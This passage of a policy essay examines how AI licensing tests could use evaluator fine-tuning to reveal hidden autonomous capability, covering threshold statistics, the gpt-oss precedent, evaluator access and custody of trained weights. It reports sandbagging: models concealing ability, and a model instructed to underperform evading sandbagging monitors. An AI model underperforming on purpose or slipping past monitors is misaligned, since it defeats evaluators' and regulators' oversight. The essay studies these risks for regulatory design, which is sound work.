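A version of the candidate from before its agent training could be a better match than another company's model, but only if the evaluators know that it lacked the ability. They should use several reference models, including one known to have a hidden ability, so that they can check that fine-tuning can recover it.

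### Whether the result is fair to the developer

Even if the experiment is convincing, the developer can object that the result is unfair. It may have sold the model without agent training to keep it below the threshold, and it now needs a licence because of an agent that the evaluators built. The regulator can reply that the developer is being held responsible only for how easily its own model becomes an agent, a property the model had before the evaluators trained it.

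The regulator's reply is more convincing if the same training does much less for comparable models. If a set of demonstrations turns almost any model into a good agent, the result reflects the demonstrations at least as much as the model being tested. Ease of conversion also depends on the available data and methods, and the "readily convertible" standard in firearms law reflects this kind of dependence. It is a property of the model in the way that flood risk is a property of a house, even though the risk also depends on the river. A law can reasonably consider such a risk, but the developer only partly controls it.

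Fairness therefore depends partly on what the developer could have foreseen. One reason the European Commission gives for placing risk duties on companies that make very large modifications is that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how these will change a model's systemic risk. The same reasoning suggests that developers should answer for changes they can foresee. A week of training on public demonstrations is easy to foresee, and most developers could try it themselves before release. The effect of training on a secret expert dataset would be much harder to foresee, so a developer would have good reason to object to a score based on one.

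EU law may already leave original developers responsible for some changes made by others. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), neither the Act nor the guidelines state who must ensure that a modified model complies if the change is too small to make it a new model. Orrick thinks the original provider implicitly remains responsible unless the company that modified the model sells it under its own name. It advises providers to require customers by contract to report fine-tuning, submit to audits and cover any fines they cause.

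Such contracts are harder to combine with open-source release, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models apply only if users are free to modify them. But the developer chose to publish the weights knowing that people would fine-tune them, so its complaint is weaker than that of a developer who keeps a closed model secure and offers no way to train it.

The complaint's strength also depends on the legal consequence. A licence requirement can be a precaution against what people might do with the model, without implying that the developer built an agent. A fine for building an autonomous system would be unfair if the only evidence were the fine-tuned model's score, because the evaluators did the final training. If a customer's fine-tuned agent harmed someone, a court would also have to consider who trained it and whether the original developer could have prevented the harm. The Commission's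 guidelines wouldn't answer those questions, since they don't apply to liability law.

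## Turning the scores into a legal decision

A statute can deal with fine-tuning in four ways. It can forbid evaluators from fine-tuning a model, allow it, require it, or forbid it and add a safety margin to the score of the model as supplied, to account for ability the test did not bring out.

### Three models and a 50% threshold

Suppose a developer needs a licence for any model that completes at least 50 of 100 test tasks. Model A completes 20 as supplied and 58 after evaluators train it on 16 demonstrations. Model B also goes from 20 to 58, but only after training on 50,000 trajectories from a stronger model. Model C completes 54 as supplied.

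| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid fine-tuning | No licence (20%) | No licence (20%) | Licence (54%) |
| Permit fine-tuning | Depends on the evaluator | Depends on the evaluator | Licence (54%) |
| Require it, with no limit | Licence (58%) | Licence (58%) | Licence (54% before any training) |
| Require it, within a budget | Licence (58%) | Depends on the budget | Licence (54% before any training) |
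| Forbid it and add 15 points | No licence (35%) | No licence (35%) | Licence (69%) |
| Forbid it and add 38 points | Licence (58%) | Licence (58%) | Licence (92%) |

Whether each of these verdicts is a mistake depends on what the law counts. Under a law on reachable capability, the relevant outsider might be the small software company in the earlier example budget, which could spend $10,000 on everything except its engineers' time. That company could easily convert Model A. It couldn't afford to convert Model B if it had to buy the 50,000 trajectories, which would cost $100,000 at $2 each. But if somebody has already published them, the company pays only for the training. For a model with 32 billion parameters and trajectories of the length assumed earlier, that takes about 400 chip-hours and costs $1,200, so Model B should need a licence too.

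Under a law on concealed capability, Model A is still the clearer case. Sixteen demonstrations are very unlikely to teach a model enough to complete 38 more tasks, unless they contain a fact that most of the tasks require. Model B's gain is weak evidence of concealed capability, because fifty thousand trajectories could have taught it a great deal.

Luck also affects the verdicts. The rough 95% interval for a score p on n tasks is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 48% to 68% for a score of 58% and 44% to 64% for Model C's 54%. Both intervals include the 50% threshold. Model A's gain of 38 points is far too large to be luck, but luck could explain why its final score is above 50%.

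The statute therefore has to specify who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must show that the whole interval lies above 50%, a model needs a licence only if it completes at least 60 tasks, and none of the three models does. If the developer must show that the whole interval lies below 50%, a model avoids the licence only if it completes 40 or fewer. The table compares the score itself with 50%, which is simpler, but a model with a true success rate of 45% would complete 50 or more tasks about 18% of the time.

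Using 400 tasks would narrow the interval for a 58% score to about 53–63%, which is enough to decide Model A's case. Model C would need about 600 tasks. The interval doesn't account for differences between training runs. A second run on the same 16 demonstrations might produce a better or worse agent, so the procedure that evaluators fix in advance can include several training runs and average their scores.

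### What each rule gets wrong

A law that forbids fine-tuning wrongly clears models like A and models that conceal their ability. It wrongly restricts few models, but it can restrict one whose supplied score comes partly from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra failed with that flaw, recalled a different published one, and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated Astra's score of 100% on that benchmark. A developer can also exploit the ban by selling an unfinished agent.

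Allowing evaluators to fine-tune without requiring it makes the outcome depend on who does the test. Model A's developer would need a licence if the evaluator trains the model, but not if the evaluator has only a week and no way to train it. Developers would look for evaluators who can't train the model, or would offer access too late for training. Evaluators might also stop producing fine-tuned scores if they expect a lawsuit over every one. The rule would therefore often have the same effect as a ban on fine-tuning.

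Requiring fine-tuning correctly restricts Model A, but without a limit on data and money it also restricts models whose ability came from the evaluators' training. It can wrongly clear a model too, because fine-tuning sometimes lowers a score. Counting the higher of the scores before and after fine-tuning fixes that, but gives a borderline model two chances to cross the threshold by luck. For the model with a true rate of 45%, the chance of a wrong restriction would rise from 18% to as much as 33%.

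A developer could exploit the requirement by making its model hard to fine-tune. Wallace and colleagues hope for methods that prevent users from tuning open models towards certain tasks. If such a method stops outsiders, it reduces the capabilities they can get from the model, and the developer deserves the lower score. But if it only defeats the standard procedure in the regulations, an outsider can still get the agent by changing the learning rate. Evaluators therefore need some freedom to vary the procedure within their budget.

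A safety margin is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to build a more autonomous model. Its weakness is that models gain very different amounts from training. Strong agents gained 3 to 11 points in the studies described earlier, while the sandbagging models Cedar and Oak gained 28 and 36. A margin of 15 points would clear Model A but restrict a model like DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which training raised only from 40% to 43%. A margin of 38 points would restrict Model A, but the developer of any model that scored 12% or more would also need a licence. No margin can separate A from B, because both score 20% as supplied. A developer can also get past a fixed margin by hiding more ability than the margin allows for.

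The EU code of practice already uses a margin for a narrower purpose. According to the copy of its *Safety & Security Chapter* put online by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, a developer can do less testing if its model is at least as safe as an accepted reference model. The comparison must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information. The code doesn't say how wide, which may be fine when the developer makes the judgement, but a licensing threshold would need a number.

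The most defensible rule is to require fine-tuning within a published budget and keep a large margin for developers who don't give evaluators the access to do it. A developer who expects refusal to add 38 points to their model's score has a good reason to cooperate. Model C doesn't need fine-tuning, because an as-supplied score above the threshold should be enough by itself, provided the evaluators have ruled out leaked test tasks.

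### Why both scores and the training record matter

Models A and B score the same as each other both before and after training, so only the training record distinguishes them. Using the fine-tuned score alone would also miss the important difference between a model that already scores 58% as supplied, which can act autonomously today, and Model A, which somebody would need to train first.

That difference can affect the remedy. If only the fine-tuned score crosses the threshold, the regulator could let the developer sell the model on condition that it keeps the weights secure and offers no fine-tuning. Those conditions would do nothing about Model C.

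A single score can be badly misleading, as OpenAI's gpt-oss shows. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure what it knew. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

Leaving out the refused questions is an easier correction but a less reliable one. Astra scored 48.44% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and 63.46% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. This kind of adjustment usually assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which may be harder. For an autonomy test, it is better to stop the model from refusing and run the tasks again.

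The training record should list the source of the data, the number of examples and passes over them, the computing power, the staff hours and every training run, including those the evaluators abandoned. It should also plot the score against the amount of training. If Model A's score rises above 50% after four demonstrations and then levels off, the evaluators probably removed a simple obstacle. If Model B's score climbs slowly and exceeds 50% only after 40,000 trajectories, its developer has a much better argument that the evaluators taught it the ability.

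### The gpt-oss precedent

OpenAI has already used scores from fine-tuned models in deciding whether to release a model. In the 2025 gpt-oss experiment described earlier, it tested whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models, up to "High", a level of dangerous capability in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company tested modified versions because it can't add safeguards or revoke access once the weights are public.

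The team first used reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. It then made two specialised versions. It trained the biology version on web browsing and on public and internal biology datasets, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. It trained the hacking version on the 264 security puzzles described earlier, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop that training, and blocked websites that contained solutions. This is close to the separation of training, development and test tasks that a legal test would need.

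Wallace and colleagues compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below High. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. The hacking version scored 3 points below o3 on the professional puzzles. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without help. The biology version was generally the best of the open-weight models, but on most tests at least one other model scored close to it.

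OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this training, and OpenAI released the original model. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to that decision. The company treated the score of a fine-tuned model it never released as evidence about the model it did release, and a statute that used a fine-tuned score would do the same.

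The team didn't fine-tune the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so this doesn't undermine the conclusion that gpt-oss added little. Using o3 as the measure of High is a bigger problem. In an outside review, METR (2025) pointed out that o3 had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so the rating seemed to depend especially on the fourth, ProtocolQA, in which models look for errors in laboratory protocols. METR recommended training on data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols with inserted errors. Every model still scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA.

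METR also asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology but did not share them, and described the decision as holistic. A company can decide its own releases that way, but a developer who needs a licence because of a score is entitled to know the threshold in advance.

The review was narrow. The reviewers could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and METR did not evaluate the model as a whole or the merits of releasing it. METR and two other reviewers, the nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. OpenAI did all the fine-tuning itself.

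For an autonomy test, the most important gap is that OpenAI did not fine-tune the model for AI self-improvement, the third category in its framework and the closest to general autonomous work. Wallace and colleagues thought the model was far from High in that category and that a little more training probably wouldn't change this. They may have been right, since well-trained agents tend to gain little, but a legal test would have to check this. Because the results supported the release, the case also doesn't show whether a company would accept a fine-tuned score that blocked a release.

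### What developers report now

Few companies report in much detail how they elicit their models' abilities. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared reports on eight models, each from a different company, with the EU code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation. The entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are "Not Mentioned". Google DeepMind reported scaffolding, tools, prompt engineering and repeated attempts, including 10 to 50 tries at hacking tasks. Anthropic reported similar methods and tests of a helpful-only version of its model, which isn't trained to refuse harmful requests.

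OpenAI reported "custom post-training", giving helpful-only versions as an example, but did not specify which tests used it. The comparison lists no fine-tuning on practice tasks for any of the eight. However, it covers GPT-5 and not gpt-oss, the one OpenAI model with a published attempt at such fine-tuning. Companies may also do work they don't describe.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported more results from helpful-only versions. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, gives both helpful-only and ordinary scores for several biology tests. Removing the refusals made little difference. The score rose from 0.42 to 0.45 on a test about how coronaviruses enter cells and fell from 0.40 to 0.35 on one about protein function. Before release, SecureBio also tested a helpful-only version, which reached 83% of the published performance on a task that involved reproducing published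 biology models.

Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. That version fell well short of the ability needed, while the fully trained model refused to take part. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 in its influence campaign test. Helpful-only versions are useful for testing autonomy because a refusal would otherwise look like an inability. But removing refusals doesn't give a model practice at long tasks, so a helpful-only score can't replace a score after agentic fine-tuning.

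OpenAI also now publishes provisional thresholds for some of its biology tests and explains how it chose them, which was partly by surveying 14 outside experts. This is an improvement on gpt-oss, for which it did not publish its criteria. The highest level for hacking in OpenAI's framework, Critical, is close to a legal definition of autonomy. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

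When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests, the model could do so without being detected, even by monitors designed to catch sandbagging. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags without instructions, but it means an evaluator can't rely on reading the model's reasoning to rule that out, which further strengthens the case for fine-tuning.

### Access, time and computing power

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators' access into three levels. At the lowest level, evaluators can send inputs and read outputs, and they may also get a helpful-only version of the model and its written reasoning. The middle level also lets them fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities it gives to each word. At the highest level, they can inspect the model's internal signals and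 choose the mathematical objective of the training.

An autonomy test that fine-tunes the model on demonstrations needs at least the middle level of access. Evaluators could also use the probabilities to measure how much information the model took from its training, as Donoway and colleagues do. Reinforcement learning would usually need the highest level, unless the developer runs the algorithm for the evaluators.

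Charnock and colleagues think the middle level of access is "clearly within reach" for leading companies today, but they read the EU code as requiring only the lowest level for outside evaluators, though they say other readings are possible. The code's Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning as an elicitation method, but Appendix 3.4, on access, doesn't mention it. A statute that requires fine-tuning should give evaluators an explicit right to do it, either with the weights or through an interface that doesn't filter their data.

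The rest of Appendix 3.4 is a good starting point. In the Future of Life Institute copy, it gives evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, relevant information about training data and past results, and enough computing power to repeat tests. It also provides engineering support to find software faults and refusals that lower scores. Staff can qualify by having a doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation or having three years' relevant experience. For this test, some of them should have trained agents before, since an inexperienced team could easily miss abilities that a competent outsider would find.

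The code's example of 20 business days matches the four weeks in the earlier example budget, but developers have often given evaluators much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also warn that a model may change during a longer evaluation. OpenAI, for instance, tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. A regulator could record a digital fingerprint of the weights when the test begins and require a new test, or at least a short check, if the released weights differ.

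Appendix 3.5 normally requires independent outside evaluators, but it makes an exception for a developer that fails to find qualified ones after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In a licensing system, that exception would let developers benefit from an unsuccessful search. The regulator should assign the evaluators and charge the developer for the work, with a government team as the fallback. This would also stop developers from choosing the evaluator least likely to train the model well.

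### Trade secrets and the right to contest

A developer has legitimate reasons to limit what evaluators see. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that evaluators who work for several companies might carry one company's methods to another. They list safeguards such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, logs of everything the evaluators do, and secure rooms on the developer's premises, all of which are ordinary in other industries. If evaluators work through an interface, the weights never have to leave the developer's servers.

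The last safeguard conflicts with keeping the test tasks secret, because the tasks pass through those same servers. Secure enclaves, which are areas of a computer that shield data from its owner, could protect both sides. Charnock and colleagues say enclaves must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for computations this large. Until then, a neutral facility that holds both the weights and the tasks may be the best option for models near the threshold.

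Confidentiality must not give the developer control over the result. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of gpt-oss. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison with an earlier draft of the research paper, though it didn't change its conclusions. In a legal test, the evaluator should send the full report to the regulator and let the developer propose redactions only for trade secrets. The scores and the amount of training should always be public.

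The developer also needs a way to contest the result. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter asked the European Commission for a "rapid and reliable mechanism" to challenge the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. A fine-tuned score is more open to dispute than a count of operations. The developer should receive the training data, the training record and the scores for each task family, and be allowed to have an independent expert inspect the secret test tasks. Good grounds for a challenge would include leaked answers, training beyond the budget, grading errors, or a reference model that gained almost as much from the same training.

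A retest on new tasks is a fair remedy, but the developer shouldn't get to choose the best result. If Model C's true success rate is 54%, it has about an 18% chance of scoring below 50% on a new set of 100 tasks. With three retests, it has about a 45% chance of scoring below 50% at least once. The regulator should pool the results. A first score of 54% and a second of 47% would then count as 101 successes in 200 tasks, or 50.5%.

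While the challenge is under way, the developer shouldn't release the weights. A closed service is easier to stop, so the regulator could let it continue with temporary restrictions.

### Custody of the trained model

If fine-tuning works, the evaluators have made a more autonomous model than the one they received, and possibly one without refusal training. They should test it without live internet access, on machines that hold no other valuable data, and with a person able to stop it at any time. OpenAI adopted stricter controls on training and testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For Astra, it added encryption of the weights, tighter access controls, and monitoring that alerts staff who can halt the work.

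Appendix 4.2 of the code sets out similar protection for a developer's unreleased weights. It calls for a register of every device that stores a copy, encryption in storage and in transit, and alerts if somebody copies them to an unapproved device. A statute should apply the same duties to evaluators. The duties should cover even small sets of added weights, because these are easy to copy: an adaptation with 65,536 numbers at 16 bits each takes up about 130 kilobytes, which is small enough to email.

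Deleting the trained model immediately would protect the public but could deprive the developer of evidence for a challenge. A custodian could keep one encrypted copy until the deadline for a challenge passes, then delete it and certify that no other copies remain. Wallace and colleagues published only a general description of their method and did not release the trained weights.

Deleting the trained weights achieves least for the models that are easiest to convert. Anyone with Model A's original weights and the 16 demonstrations could rebuild the agent in minutes or hours, so the demonstrations need as much protection as the trained weights. If the demonstrations came from a public dataset, protecting them won't help, and the regulator should assume that others can build the same agent.
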